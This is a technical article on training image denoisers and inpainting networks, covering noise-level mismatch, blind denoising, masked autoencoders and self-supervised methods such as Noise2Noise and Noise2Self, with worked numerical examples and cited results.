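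Noise can also be stronger in use than in training. If a network trained at variance 0.12 receives images taken in poorer light, with noise of variance 0.48, its gain along each of the ten patterns stays at 0.893. Per pattern, it loses (1 − 0.893)² = 0.011 of the picture and lets through 0.893² × 0.48 = 0.383 of the noise, for a total error of 3.94 across the ten patterns. The best gain for this noise is 1/1.48 = 0.676, with an error of 3.24. The extra error is modest because the linear network removes the noise in the other 90 directions whatever its strength.

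A nonlinear network can do worse. For the single pixel that is 0 or 1 with equal probability, the denoiser trained with uniform noise between −0.6 and 0.6 rounds each reading to 0 or 1 unless it lies between 0.4 and 0.6. Doubling the noise range to ±1.2 quadruples the variance. If the denoiser still outputs 0 or 1 for readings outside its training range, a quarter of the black pixels then come out white, and a quarter of the white ones black. The average squared error is 0.27, compared with 0.25 for answering 0.5 every time and 0.15 for a denoiser trained on the stronger noise.

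*Beyond Fixed Inference* (2026) lists oversmoothing, lost fine detail and artifacts as the visible effects of such mismatches in photographs. Performance can drop substantially when the noise is much stronger or much weaker than in training.

### One strength or many

When the noise level is unknown, the obvious approach is to train on several strengths, but a linear network can only find a compromise between them. If half the training images have noise of variance 0.12 and half 0.48, its best gain is 1/1.3 = 0.769. Its error is then 1.24 on the weaker noise, 3.37 on the stronger, and 0.53 on clean images. A network trained only at variance 0.12 has an error of 0.11 on clean images.

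A nonlinear network can do better by estimating the noise level from the image. In the worked example, 90 directions contain only noise, and the average square of the values along them estimates the noise variance. For Gaussian noise, this estimate is typically wrong by about 15%. If the true variance is 0.12 and the estimate is 0.138, the gain falls from 0.893 to 0.879, which adds only about 0.002 to the error. A network that estimates the level this way is therefore almost as good at every strength as one built for that strength.

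The estimate of the noise level gets better as images get larger. In *Is Noise Conditioning Necessary for Denoising Generative Models?*, Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2025) calculate that, for one known image blended with a share t of noise, the remaining uncertainty about t has a variance of about t²/(2d), where d is the number of pixel values. For a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels, the error is about 0.6% of t. The calculation leaves out the variation between images, which can look like a change in the noise.

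*A statistical theory for blind denoising* (Shen, 2026) includes this variation. If the clean images have intrinsic dimension k, roughly the number of directions in which they vary, the squared error of the best possible estimate is of order 1/d + k²/d², up to logarithmic factors. Both terms shrink as the number of pixels d grows, but the second increases with the variety of the images. With k = 10 in the worked example, the two terms are equal, so the noise and the variety of the images contribute about equally to the uncertainty. Shen assumes that the distribution of clean images is known exactly, whereas a trained network only approximates it.

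Experiments with trained networks suggest that they come close. *Blind denoising diffusion models and the blessings of dimensionality* compares two U-Nets with about 13 million weights on faces and bedrooms of 80 by 80 pixels. The networks were identical except that only one received the noise level as an extra input. Their errors on test images were nearly the same across the whole range of levels. When the network with the extra input was given too low a level, it left noise in the output, and when it was given too high a level, it blurred the output. Leaving out the input removes this source of error, but also removes a control that a user might want.

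The same paper trained some networks to output the clean image and others to output the noise to be subtracted. Only the networks that output the clean image continued to work at noise levels beyond their training range. The paper suggests that this is because networks represent constants more easily than the identity. Under very heavy noise, the best estimate of the clean image is nearly constant, whereas the noise to be subtracted is nearly the whole input. *The Geometry of Noise* (2026) proves a related result for image generation, that networks which predict the noise are unstable if they do not receive its level.

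Generation is a harder test than restoration because a generator applies the denoiser many times, so small errors add up. Sun and colleagues still found that most generators got only slightly worse when they weren't given the noise level, and some improved, although one variant failed completely. They also designed a version to work without the noise level. On CIFAR-10 photographs it scored 2.23, against 1.97 for a leading model that receives the level, on a measure of the distance between generated and real images where lower is better.

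Earlier work changed the noise strength on a fixed schedule instead of drawing it at random. In *Scheduled Denoising Autoencoders*, Geras and Sutton (2014) started with heavy masking noise and lowered it step by step so that the network would learn large features before fine ones. They trained a linear classifier on the codes for CIFAR-10 photographs and measured its error rate.

| Code size | Best single strength | Falling strength |
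|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 45.34% | 43.01% |
| 2,000 | 41.95% | 40.1% |
| 5,000 | 38.64% | 36.77% |

Rising schedules gave no benefit, and the best one reached 41.97% with 2,000 code entries. Drawing a new strength at random for each batch of images gave 44.85%, worse than the best single strength. The experiment used a network with one hidden layer and measured how useful the codes were for classification, not how well the network removed noise, so this result does not necessarily contradict the modern practice of using random levels. The falling schedule's advantage shrank to 0.77 percentage points with 5,000 entries when Geras and Sutton trained the encoder further with labels.

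Lowering the noise strength during training is risky for restoration because the final stage uses only weak noise. A linear layer trained long enough at that stage ends up with the gain for weak noise, regardless of the earlier stages. A denoiser that has to handle every strength needs to train on all of them until the end. Strong noise produces the largest errors and can dominate the loss, so it can help to sample weak levels more often, as the blind U-Net's training did.

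### The whole image or parts of it

Adding noise to the whole image during training suits cameras that produce noise in every pixel. When the damage is local, such as a scratch or a stain, this noise makes the network smooth undamaged regions. Bauer and Müller (2025), in *Noise & Pattern*, attribute this smoothing to the network averaging over several plausible originals.

One detector for defects in manufactured goods compares a photograph with a network's repaired version of it. The network is trained on photographs of flawless products with artificial defects pasted in. The defects vary in opacity, in shape, from broad blobs to thin curves, and in texture, which comes from photographs of real materials so that the network does not simply learn to recognise artificial patterns. Networks trained without the thin curves consistently failed to remove thin defects completely.

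The unusual part of their method is a small amount of Gaussian noise ε, which they add to both the input and the target. If x̂ is the image with the pasted defect and x is the flawless one, the loss is

‖h(x̂ + ε) − (x + ε)‖².

The network thus has to remove the defect and keep the noise. When the noise has a small variance σ² and the network is nearly linear around the input, the loss is approximately

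‖h(x̂) − x‖² + σ² × ‖J − I‖²,

where J is the table of sensitivities of every output pixel to every input pixel, I is the same table for the identity, and the last factor is the sum of the squared differences between their entries. With a clean target, the penalty pulls the sensitivities towards zero, but here it pulls them towards copying.

Keeping the small noise in the target trains the network to reproduce it, but the pasted defects train the network to remove it. Suppose the defects have variance 0.1 in some direction that contains no picture, and the small noise has variance 0.001. A linear layer with gain g has an error of 0.1g² + 0.001(1 − g)², which is lowest at g of about 0.01, so it removes nearly all of both the defects and the small noise. The method needs a nonlinear network, which can tell fine grain from a compact patch and treat them differently.

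Keeping the grain makes sense for defect detection, because any harmless detail the network removes shows up as a difference and can look like a defect. Bauer and Müller tested this on MVTec AD, a set of 5,354 photographs in 15 categories, using a separate network for each category. They scored how often the detector ranked a random defective pixel above a random normal one. Adding the small noise raised this score in all 15 categories, by 0.01 to 1.45 percentage points. The table lists a gain of 0.09 for capsules, but the scores beside it, 99.18 and 98.09, differ by 1.09. The gains are small partly because the scores without noise were already between 97.5 and 99.8.

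The comparison supports using small noise, but it does not test local corruption against noise over the whole image. Bauer and Müller also recommend drawing a new noise strength for each training image, between zero and a maximum, because a fixed strength specializes the network to that level. Their loss is unsuitable for restoring grainy photographs, where the grain is part of the damage.

### Noise on pixels or on a compressed version

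Many image generators compress an image and then add noise to the compressed version. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Deconstructing Denoising Diffusion Models for Self-Supervised Learning*, investigated which parts of such a generator matter for learning features. They changed one of these generators step by step until it resembled a classical denoising autoencoder. After each change, they trained a linear classifier on the encoder's features and measured its accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

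Compressing the images before adding noise mattered most. Principal component analysis reduced each patch of 16 by 16 pixels from 768 colour values to 32 numbers. Accuracy was 65.1% with noise added to these numbers, but 23.6% with noise added directly to the pixels of 256 by 256 images. Shrinking the images to 64 by 64 pixels raised the accuracy of the pixel version to 58.5%, which shows that much of the problem came from adding independent noise to a very large number of values. The type of compressor made little difference, and principal component analysis did about as well as a VAE.

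The strength and variety of the noise mattered less. A schedule that spent less time on very noisy images raised accuracy from 59.0% to 63.4%, although the generated images got worse. The final model reached 64.5% when trained on many noise levels and 61.5% when trained on one. Chen and colleagues conclude that varying the noise level works like adding variety to the training data, and that it helps but is not essential.

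These accuracies measure the quality of the features, and noise in a compressed space can be a poor choice for removing noise from pixels. In the worked example, an image is compressed to the amounts of its ten patterns. Training noise that changes only these amounts leaves the other 90 directions empty, as they are when a plain autoencoder trains on clean images. A linear layer that starts as the identity then learns the gain of 0.893 along the patterns but keeps copying everything else. On ordinary pixel noise of variance 0.12, its error is 11.9, almost the same as the copier's. Someone who wants both good features and clean output can also add some noise to the pixels.

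### Testing on unfamiliar noise

An experiment in electron microscopy shows why a test should include unfamiliar noise. Lee, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning Pipeline for Denoising Low Signal-To-Noise Ratio*, trained several denoisers, including an autoencoder, on images of platinum particles. All of them produced distinct columns of atoms on platinum. On images of gold and cobalt, the autoencoder and two other learned denoisers blurred the atoms until they were hard to make out. A much smaller network that predicts each pixel from its neighbours and a simple filter that averages over space and time both kept the atoms visible.

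The images differed in more than their noise. An atom was about 40 pixels wide in the platinum images and about 10 in the others, and the range of pixel values also differed. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a denoiser can look excellent on familiar images and fail on new ones, but it does not show how much of the failure the noise caused.

A test for a new denoiser can follow these steps:

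1. Measure the noise in the images that the network will receive. Half the average squared difference between two frames of a still scene estimates the noise variance, and the same differences show whether neighbouring pixels have correlated noise.
2. Choose a range of training strengths around the measured one, and draw a fresh strength and fresh noise each time an image is used.
3. Keep at least one strength and one kind of corruption out of training. The strength should lie outside the training range, and the kind should differ in a way that matters, for example blotchy noise if the training noise was independent between pixels.
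4. Check that the held-out noise really is unfamiliar. *InDeed* (2025) compares its denoiser with a rival trained on Gaussian noise of standard deviation 15 and notes that this was close to the noise in the real photographs used for testing. The rival's result there says little about unfamiliar noise.
5. Use separate validation images to settle the remaining choices, with corruptions other than the held-out ones. Otherwise the held-out noise gradually becomes part of the training.
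6. Report the error on clean images beside the error on each corruption, and give the copier's error for comparison.

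## Training a model to fill in missing blocks

A network can learn to fill holes the same way it learns to remove noise, by training on corrupted images with the complete images as targets. Missing blocks are harder to repair than noise, though, and the result depends on what the training masks look like and whether the network receives their positions as input.

### Why a block is harder than noise

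A network can infer an erased pixel only from other pixels, and erasing a block removes the nearby ones, which are the most useful. When 25% of the pixels are erased at random, the chance that all eight neighbours of a given pixel are erased too is about 1 in 65,000. When a 5 by 5 block is erased, nine of its 25 pixels have no visible neighbour, and the centre pixel is three steps from the nearest visible one.

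A missing pixel is harder to predict the farther it is from visible pixels. For example, the pixels in a row might have Gaussian values with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9 between neighbours, multiplied by 0.9 for each further step. Predicting a missing pixel from the nearest visible pixel on each side then leaves an average squared error of 0.10 if those pixels are one step away, 0.31 at three steps and 0.78 at ten. Guessing the average value gives an error of 1, so visible pixels help little at the centre of a wide gap. *From Linearity to Non-Linearity* (Bisulco, Balestriero and colleagues, 2025) reports that the correlation between pixels fell with distance in all five image datasets measured.

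A block of zeros can also be part of the original image. In images of handwritten digits, the background is black, so a black block across a stroke looks like a gap between two strokes.

Even when a network locates the hole correctly, several pictures may fit the visible pixels equally well. Training with squared error then leads the network to output a blurred average of them, as it does at noisy edges. *Posterior Continuation with Noise-Conditioned Frequency Exposure for Diffusion Inverse Problems* (2026) describes a restoration method based on an image generator. The method's advantage over competing methods was smaller on box-shaped holes than on blurred or low-resolution images, which the paper attributes to the lack of any measurement inside the box.

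### When the network knows where the hole is

In the worked example, the 75 pixels around a missing 5 by 5 block, whose position is known, determine the amounts of the ten patterns, so the error can be 0. If the visible pixels have noise of variance 0.12, solving for the amounts by least squares gives an error of about 1.7, compared with 1.2 for a complete noisy image. If the clean images contain faint texture in the other 90 directions, there are 100 unknowns and only 75 visible pixels, so some error remains even without noise.

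The weights that solve for the ten amounts depend on which pixels are visible. A single linear map with fixed weights cannot restore the image for every mask position. Suppose a fixed map returns the correct picture both for the complete image and when any one of its four 5-by-5-pixel quadrants is set to zero. Because the map is linear, its output for the complete image is the sum of its outputs for the four quadrants taken separately. Erasing any one quadrant doesn't change the output, so each quadrant contributes zero. The output for the complete image is therefore zero, which contradicts the assumption that the map returns the correct picture.

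If every image were missing exactly one quadrant, a fixed map could work, with each visible quadrant supplying a third of the picture. But that map would make complete images a third too bright, and in general no fixed map works for all 36 positions of a 5 by 5 block. The network therefore has to change its weights depending on the mask, which requires either the mask as an additional input or nonlinear layers that can detect the hole.

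Mas, Morros and colleagues (2026), in *Mask-aware inference with State-Space Models*, measured the value of this additional input by comparing networks that treat the filler in a hole as ordinary data with versions that use the mask to ignore it. Both kinds trained on incomplete images. The tasks were completing sparse distance measurements from a laser scanner, classifying photographs with missing regions, and filling holes in pictures of faces.

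| Task | Measure | Without the mask | With the mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance maps | Root mean squared error (lower is better) | 1.80 m | 1.38 m |
| Masked photographs | Correct label among the top five guesses | 25.6% | 34.9% |
| Holes in faces | FID, a distance between the statistics of real and filled images (lower is better) | 40.02 | 39.99 |

The mask helped greatly on the first two tasks but hardly at all on the faces, probably because a network trained to fill artificial holes in faces learns to detect them without the mask. A more elaborate version reached an FID of 37.88, but it also had new connections between layers, so the mask alone may not explain that gain. Once the network had the mask, the choice of filler mattered little. The error on distance maps was 1.415 m when zeros filled the missing parts and 1.383 m when the network learned the filler.

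A network that relies on a mask needs the mask to be accurate. If the mask misses part of a scratch, the network treats that part as valid data and may reproduce it. If the mask is too large, the network discards good pixels and has to guess them. Accurate masks are also slow to draw by hand, and many damaged images don't come with one.

### When the network has to find the hole

Filling in without a mask is called blind inpainting. *Blind Inpainting with Object-aware Discrimination for Artificial Marker Removal* (2023) splits the work between two branches of a network. One produces a fill F for the whole image and the other a map M, with a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel. The output is

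M × F + (1 − M) × input.

Where M is 0, the output is the input, so any damaged pixel that the map misses stays damaged. In the worked example, suppose the fill is perfect. If the map misses 5 of the 25 erased pixels, those five stay at zero and the error is 0.5. If M is 0.5 over the whole block, half of the damage remains at every pixel and the error is 0.625. If the map marks an undamaged pixel as damaged, a guess replaces the correct value.

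The training masks determine what the network learns to look for. *VCNet* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) points out that even a simple linear classifier can tell a patch of constant colour or pure noise from a natural image patch. A network trained on patches filled this way can learn to recognise the filler without learning whether a region fits its surroundings. It then fails on other kinds of damage, such as graffiti. By this argument, the random values that Mask2Restore puts in its blocks are also easy to recognise. *BVINet* (2025) makes a similar criticism of the damage usually added to training videos.

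Wang and colleagues fill the holes in their training images with pieces of other photographs, so that no small patch looks damaged by itself. They draw the holes as irregular brush strokes, because a network could otherwise learn to detect rectangles. They also blend the edges of the holes into the image, because a sharp seam would reveal where the holes are. Their network removed graffiti, plain colours and noise, although its training images contained none of these.

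The method first predicts the mask and then fills the hole. Errors in the predicted mask could cause severe artifacts, so the mask has values between 0 and 1, which lets the filling stage still use pixels whose status is uncertain. The mask network alone tended to mark large regions, but training it together with the filling stage led it to mark only the parts that clashed with their surroundings. That makes the repair easier, but a plausible piece of foreign content can stay in the image, so the approach is better suited to producing realistic-looking pictures than to faithful restoration.

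Solomon, Leburu and Chung (2026), in *Variational Sparse Paired Autoencoders (vsPAIR) for Inverse Problems and Uncertainty Quantification*, tested a case in which the value used to fill the missing blocks also occurs in clean images. In 28 by 28 pixel images of handwritten digits, they set ten randomly placed 5 by 5 blocks to the background value. The blocks could overlap, and the networks did not receive their positions. Three of the four models used one encoder for damaged images, another for clean ones, and a learned map between the two codes. The fourth went directly from the damaged image to the clean one. Three of the four models had random codes, so they could produce different repairs of the same image.

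| Model | Error of one repair | Error of the average of 30 repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Paired, fixed codes | 0.0576 | – |
| Paired, random codes | 0.0661 | 0.0539 |
| Paired, random codes, mostly zeros | 0.0762 | 0.0643 |
| Direct, random codes, mostly zeros | 0.0841 | 0.0685 |

The average of many repairs has a lower error than a single repair because it is closer to the conditional mean. The comparison omits the error of the unrepaired image, so it ranks the models but doesn't measure how much they repaired.

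The variation between repairs was about five times as large at erased pixels as elsewhere, and it was larger there for every test image. The networks had therefore learned something about where information was missing, even though the holes were the same colour as the background. But the variation was roughly a tenth the size of the actual errors, so the networks were overconfident. One damaged digit was a 9 but could also have been a 4 or an 8. The paired model with ordinary random codes redrew its visible strokes and varied little in the missing region, so anyone relying on that variation would have thought the digit was clear.

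### Shape, size and share of the masks

Filling in scattered missing pixels mostly trains a network to interpolate between neighbours. Vincent and colleagues describe an extreme case where inputs come in identical pairs. If only one input is missing, the network can copy its twin and learn nothing else. If a larger random share is missing, the twin is often missing too, and the network has to use more distant inputs. On handwritten digits, their filters grew from small blobs to strokes and parts of digits as the missing share rose. They credit Seung (1998) with earlier work on connected holes, which trained a network to restore images in which a randomly placed square had been set to zero.

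In *Learning Deep Representations Using Convolutional Auto-encoders with Symmetric Skip Connections*, Dong, Mao and colleagues (2016) compared corrupting training images with Gaussian pixel noise, one large missing block or many small ones. They judged each method by how well the encoder classified images after further training with labels. Pixel noise worked better when the images were small and labels were plentiful. They write that using many small blocks "always wins" in all other cases. They include no table comparing the three methods, so the size of the difference is unknown.

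Dong and colleagues compared pretrained starting weights with random ones. Pretraining on pixel noise raised accuracy on the CIFAR-10 photographs from 93.95% to 95.15%, and pretraining on small missing blocks raised average precision on PASCAL VOC, another set of photographs, from 67.11% to 71.25%. These results measure how useful the learned features are, not how well the network repairs images. A network that must repair one large hole still needs training on large holes. For example, extra training on scattered missing pixels did not enable NVAE to restore missing halves or squares.

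*Multitask Learning with Stochastic Interpolants* (2025) notes that filling in missing blocks traditionally requires specialised training for each mask configuration, and proposes a generator that accepts any mask at the time of use. For an ordinary autoencoder, the practical equivalent is to vary the position, shape and size of the hole each time an image is masked in training, using a range that includes the largest hole expected in use. Some training images should stay complete so that the network also learns to leave undamaged images unchanged.

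### Extra weight on the erased pixels

If a mask covers 5% of an image, 95% of the pixels in the loss are ones the network only has to pass through. Vincent and colleagues therefore proposed what they call an emphasised denoising autoencoder, which weights the two groups separately:

loss = α × squared error on corrupted pixels + β × squared error on untouched pixels.

They tried double emphasis (α = 1, β = 0.5) and full emphasis (α = 1, β = 0), and used validation images to choose between them. The table shows the percentage of test images that the resulting classifiers got wrong.

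| Corruption | Loss | Digits | Rotated digits | Digits on random pixel noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels set to zero | Equal weights | 2.84 | 9.53 | 10.30 |
| Pixels set to zero | Emphasised | 2.76 | 10.36 | 9.69 |
| Salt-and-pepper | Equal weights | 2.66 | 9.33 | 10.03 |
| Salt-and-pepper | Emphasised | 2.48 | 8.76 | 8.52 |

Emphasizing the corrupted pixels helped on all three tasks with salt-and-pepper noise. When the corruption set pixels to zero instead, emphasis made the result on rotated digits clearly worse, and the improvement on plain digits was within the margin of error. Dong and colleagues found the extra weight unnecessary when a shortcut adds the input to the network's output, because the network then only has to produce a correction, which should be zero on untouched pixels.

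When the network receives the mask as input and has enough capacity, the loss weights do not change the best output, which is the conditional mean at every pixel. They only affect what a network with limited size and training time learns to do well. When the mask is unknown, the weights change the best output. Suppose a black input pixel, given its surroundings, has a 3/4 probability of being background (value 0) and a 1/4 probability of being an erased white pixel (value 1). The best output is 0.25 if all errors count equally, 0.4 if errors on erased pixels count double, and 1 with full emphasis, where only errors on erased pixels count. A network trained with full emphasis would therefore output white wherever a white pixel could have been erased. Full emphasis is safe if the mask is known and the original pixels replace the network's output everywhere outside it.

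### Masked autoencoders

A masked autoencoder removes the missing parts from the encoder's input instead of replacing them with a value. *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* (2021) introduced the design for images, and *Foundations and Models in Modern Computer Vision* (2025) sets out the procedure:

1. Divide the image into square patches. An image of 224 by 224 pixels gives 196 patches of 16 by 16.
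2. Pick a random 75% of the patches and discard them, which leaves 49.
3. Run the encoder on these 49 patches only, together with their positions. The encoder is a transformer, a network that compares every patch with every other.
4. Insert a mask token, a learned placeholder, at each missing position.
5. Run a smaller decoder on all 196 positions to predict the pixels.
6. Compute the squared error on the missing patches only, which is full emphasis in the sense above.

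Leaving the placeholders out of the encoder reduces the number of patch pairs from 38,416 to 2,401 and can make training more than four times as fast. It also improves the codes. In the 2021 paper, the accuracy of a linear classifier on the codes dropped by 14% when the encoder received placeholders as well. The paper attributes the drop to training on inputs that are mostly placeholders, which are absent from the complete images the encoder receives later.

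The shape of the missing region also matters. Removing connected blocks of patches worked reasonably well at 50% of the image but worse at 75%. Removing patches at random leaves visible ones scattered across the image, whereas removing blocks that cover three quarters of it leaves large areas with no visible patches.

People usually train this way to get an encoder and then discard the decoder. Mas and colleagues stress that the final model is meant for complete images and has no built-in way to handle a hole. Someone who knows the mask can leave out the damaged patches, but holes rarely follow patch borders. A hole of 40 by 40 pixels can touch 16 patches of 16 by 16 pixels, so dropping them all removes 4,096 pixels to get rid of 1,600 bad ones. Keeping a partly damaged patch lets the filler affect the code.

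A network that restores whole images also needs a loss on the visible patches, since otherwise nothing trains it to reproduce them. *Latent Diffusion Models with Masked AutoEncoders* (Lee, Shin and colleagues, 2025) presents a VAE trained this way for image generation. Its encoder receives only visible patches, and its loss combines a term for the visible patches with a weighted term for the missing ones.

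### What a linear masked autoencoder learns

Bisulco and colleagues worked out how the proportion and size of missing patches affect the solution when the encoder and decoder are linear. Let W be the whole network, and let each patch be missing independently with probability m. The missing pixels are zero, and the loss compares the output with the complete image, including the visible patches.

In a linear network, the output for a masked image is the sum of the contributions of the visible patches. Each patch is present in a share 1 − m of the cases, so the average output is (1 − m)Wx. Around this average, the output varies as patches come and go, and a patch with contribution c adds m(1 − m)‖c‖² to the expected error. The loss is therefore

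‖x − (1 − m)Wx‖² + m(1 − m) × sum of ‖c‖² over all patches.

The left-hand term is a reconstruction error and the right-hand term is a penalty. If m is 0, the penalty disappears and the network is a plain autoencoder.

Masking 75% of the patches penalises the network more strongly than masking 25%, although the factor m(1 − m) is the same for both. When a share m of the patches is missing, the network has to enlarge its weights by a factor of about 1/(1 − m) to keep the output as bright as the target. Including this increase, the strength of the penalty is m/(1 − m), which is 1/3 at 25% and 3 at 75%.

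Patch size determines which pixels the penalty groups together. A prediction of size 1 that comes entirely from one patch has a penalty of 1, but if four patches contribute equally, the penalty is 4 × (1/4)² = 1/4. The penalty thus favours predictions that draw on several patches, and larger patches force the network to use pixels farther away. With single-pixel patches, the penalty in the worked example is ordinary weight decay of strength 0.1 × m(1 − m). At m = 25% this is 0.019, much weaker than the 0.12 from the noise.

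The table shows the lowest average error in the worked example for a fixed linear map and for a solver that knows the mask and computes the ten amounts from what is visible.

| Unit that disappears | Fixed map, 25% missing | Known mask, 25% missing | Fixed map, 75% missing | Known mask, 75% missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pixel | 0.32 | 0 | 2.3 | 0 |
| 5 by 5 quadrant | 0.77 | 0.04 | 4.3 | 3.2 |
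| Whole image | 2.5 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 |

Larger units are harder for both the solver and the fixed map. With quadrants, the solver fails only when all four are missing, while the fixed map also makes errors when only some are missing. In the bottom row, nothing remains to predict from, so the best fixed map is the identity, as in a plain autoencoder. Bisulco and colleagues prove more generally that masked and plain autoencoders have the same solutions if pixels are correlated only within a patch.

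When 25% of pixels are masked individually, the best fixed map multiplies the ten patterns by 1.29 to make up for the missing pixels. Because it is trained only on masked images, it makes a complete image 29% too bright, with an error of 0.84.

Bisulco and colleagues tested their analysis on a ring of 32 values in which neighbours are strongly correlated. With patches of eight values and half the patches missing, the encoder gave most weight to the values at the patch borders, since these reveal most about the adjacent patches. On CIFAR-10, linear masked autoencoders used pixels from farther away than plain or denoising ones did, and the distance increased with the patch size and the share of the image missing.

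Only part of this carried over to deep networks. Larger patches still led the network to use a wider area of the image, but the share of the image that was missing had a much weaker effect. The weights also varied from image to image, which is impossible in a linear network. Smaller patches and smaller missing shares both lowered the reconstruction error, but classification was best with small patches and a large missing share. Anyone training a model to repair images should therefore test the usual missing share of 75% before adopting it.

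### Codes of masked autoencoders under blur and occlusion

In *Robust Representation Learning in Masked Autoencoders*, Shrivastava, Rameshan and Agnihotri (2026) measured how much the code of a masked autoencoder, further trained with labels, changes when the image is damaged. They used 50 photographs from each of ten ImageNet classes and compared the codes of the clean and damaged versions by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two codes point in the same direction.

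| Damage | Similarity to the clean code | Classification accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest blur | 0.966 | 89.8% |
| Strongest blur | 0.790 | 80.8% |
| 50% of patches hidden | 0.852 | – |
| 90% of patches hidden | 0.665 | 60.8% |

The hidden patches were the ones that most influenced the network's prediction, which is a harsher test than hiding random ones. Accuracy stayed high with up to 50% of the patches hidden and fell sharply beyond 60%. The averages don't show how much the results differed between images. Under the strongest blur, the code changed little for correctly classified images (similarity about 0.915) and changed much more for the others (0.289).

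On a wider set of standard corruptions, accuracy fell more steeply with noise than with blur, weather effects or compression. Training on missing patches is thus a poor substitute for training on noise, and a model that will receive both kinds of damage should be trained on both. The further training with labels may have contributed to the robustness, so it is unclear how much came from the masking. The study measured only codes and labels, so the stable codes it found do not imply that a decoder would return a clean picture.

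## Training when no clean data exist

A denoising autoencoder needs clean targets, and many labs have none. A microscope that always works in low light, for example, produces only noisy images, and using each image as its own target rewards the network for copying the noise. Stopping training early can help, but training to the end without learning the noise requires a known difference between the picture and its corruption. The noise may differ between two images of the same scene, or between neighbouring pixels. The damage may also be limited to a few pixels or a few images.

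### Noisy targets

In Noise2Noise training, each scene has two copies, x + n and x + n′, with independent zero-mean noise. One is the input and the other the target. Under squared error, the best output is the average target for the given input, and here

average of (x + n′) given x + n = average of x given x + n,

because n′ averages to zero whatever the input is. The right side is the best output for a clean target, so the two kinds of training have the same optimum.

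In the worked example, the noise in the target adds 12 to every network's loss. This makes the loss 24 for copying the input, 22 for outputting the average image, and 13.07 for the best linear network.

*Noise2Noise* tested this on photographs and brain scans, adding new corruption to the photographs at every training step. The table shows, in decibels, how closely the outputs match the clean images. Poisson noise comes from the random arrival of photons.

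| Corruption | Clean targets | Noisy targets |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 31.63 | 31.61 |
| Poisson noise | 30.59 | 30.57 |
| Half the pixels erased | 31.85 | 32.02 |
| Brain scans with 90% of the measurements missing | 31.77 | 31.74 |

Erased pixels and missing measurements would normally shift the target's average. For the photographs, the loss therefore skipped the pixels missing from the target. For the scans, each remaining measurement was scaled up to compensate for the chance of losing it.

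Noisy targets can work better than averaged ones when the number of photographs is limited. With 2,000 shots, *Noise2Noise* first took 20 shots of each of 100 scenes and used one as the input and the average of the other 19 as the target. Pairing each shot with every other shot of the same scene instead improved the result by several tenths of a decibel. Taking two shots of each of 1,000 scenes improved it by several tenths more.

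With limited data, noisy targets can also reduce accuracy or lengthen training. On computer-rendered images, the network needed about twice as many passes through the data with noisy targets to match the quality it reached with clean ones. More data reduces these effects but does not correct a target whose average is wrong. *Nonlinear Noise2Noise for Efficient Monte Carlo Denoiser Training* (2025) splits the error into variance from noisy targets, which shrinks as samples are added, and bias from a nonlinear function, which does not.

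Clipping noisy targets can shift their average, and the network learns the shifted value. If a black pixel has uniform noise between −0.6 and 0.6 and the camera cuts off negative values, its average reading is 0.15, so the network learns to output dark grey. Many readings of exactly zero in dark areas are a sign of clipping. Compressing the brightness range of noisy rendered targets causes a similar error. Fleuret's lecture notes *Denoising autoencoders* reproduce a comparison from *Noise2Noise* in which a network reached 25.39 dB when only its inputs were compressed and 15.50 dB when the targets were compressed too.

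Noise that both copies share is harder to notice. If half the noise variance in the worked example comes from a fixed sensor pattern, the best linear network lets through half the noise in the 90 directions that contain no picture, and its error is 3.8. Averaging many frames of an evenly lit card reveals the pattern because the independent noise fades. Subtracting one frame from another hides the pattern because it cancels. The copies also have to line up pixel by pixel, and *Lightweight Data-Free Denoising for Detail-Preserving Biomedical Image Restoration* notes that such pairs are often impractical or costly to acquire.

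### Two copies from one noisy image

If the noise is Gaussian with a known variance, a single noisy image y can supply both copies. Draw fresh noise ω with the same variance and set

input = y + ω/3, target = y − 3ω.

The noise in the input is n + ω/3 and the noise in the target is n − 3ω. Their covariance per pixel is 0.12 − 0.12 = 0, so they are independent, because they are jointly Gaussian. The input has 11% more noise variance than y, and the target has ten times as much as y. *Self-Supervised Learning from Noisy and Incomplete Data* (Tachella and Davies, 2026) describes the general method, in which the factors 1/3 and 3 can be replaced by any two whose product is 1. Its recommended settings raise the input's noise variance by about 5% to 25%.

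The pair y + ω and y − ω also works for uniform noise, even though zero covariance does not imply independence there. The input y + ω equals x + n + ω. Since n and ω have the same distribution and are added to the input in the same way, they have the same average given the input. The target y − ω, which equals x + n − ω, therefore has the same average as x given the input. *Noisier2Inverse* (2025) uses this target and proves it valid for any additive noise with a known generation process, even if the noise is correlated between neighbouring pixels.

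The input now has twice the noise variance. In the worked example, averaging the linear network's outputs over many draws of ω removes the added noise and gives an error of 1.16, compared with 1.07 with clean targets. *Noisier2Noise* (2019), an earlier version of the idea, came within 0.5 dB of training on real pairs.

Both methods depend on correct assumptions about the noise. If the true variance is 0.12 and the added noise is scaled for 0.10, the factors 1/3 and 3 leave a covariance of 0.02 between the noise in the input and the noise in the target. The best linear network then keeps 15% of the noise in directions that contain no picture. Tachella and Davies report that on handwritten digits, errors of more than 10% in the noise level can significantly worsen performance.

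They also describe a method for Gaussian noise of unknown strength, which trains the network so that S, the summed sensitivity of the output pixels to their own input pixels, averages zero. This removes the reward for copying, whatever the noise variance. The constraint excludes the best denoiser, whose S is positive, but the error increases only slightly if that denoiser removes most of the noise. In the worked example with Gaussian noise, the error rises from 1.07 to 1.18.

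### Predicting each pixel from the others

A stricter constraint works when the noise distribution is unknown. The network may use every input pixel except the one it is predicting. If the noise has mean zero and is independent between pixels given the clean image, the output at a pixel cannot correlate with the noise there, so the reward for copying disappears:

loss on the noisy image = error to the clean image + noise variance summed over all pixels.

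Batson and Royer (2019) prove this in *Noise2Self* and show that the best output for a pixel is its average clean value given all the other pixels. In the worked example, if the patterns cover the image evenly, the best linear predictor that uses only the other pixels has an error of 1.18. Leaving out the pixel itself loses little information because the other 99 pixels also reveal the amounts of the ten patterns.

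Mixing some of the noisy pixel back into the prediction recovers part of the lost accuracy. Batson and Royer derive the best weight for the prediction, the noise variance divided by the loss per pixel. Here that is 0.12/0.132 = 0.91, and the mixture's error is 1.07, the same as with clean targets. Computing this weight requires knowing the noise variance.

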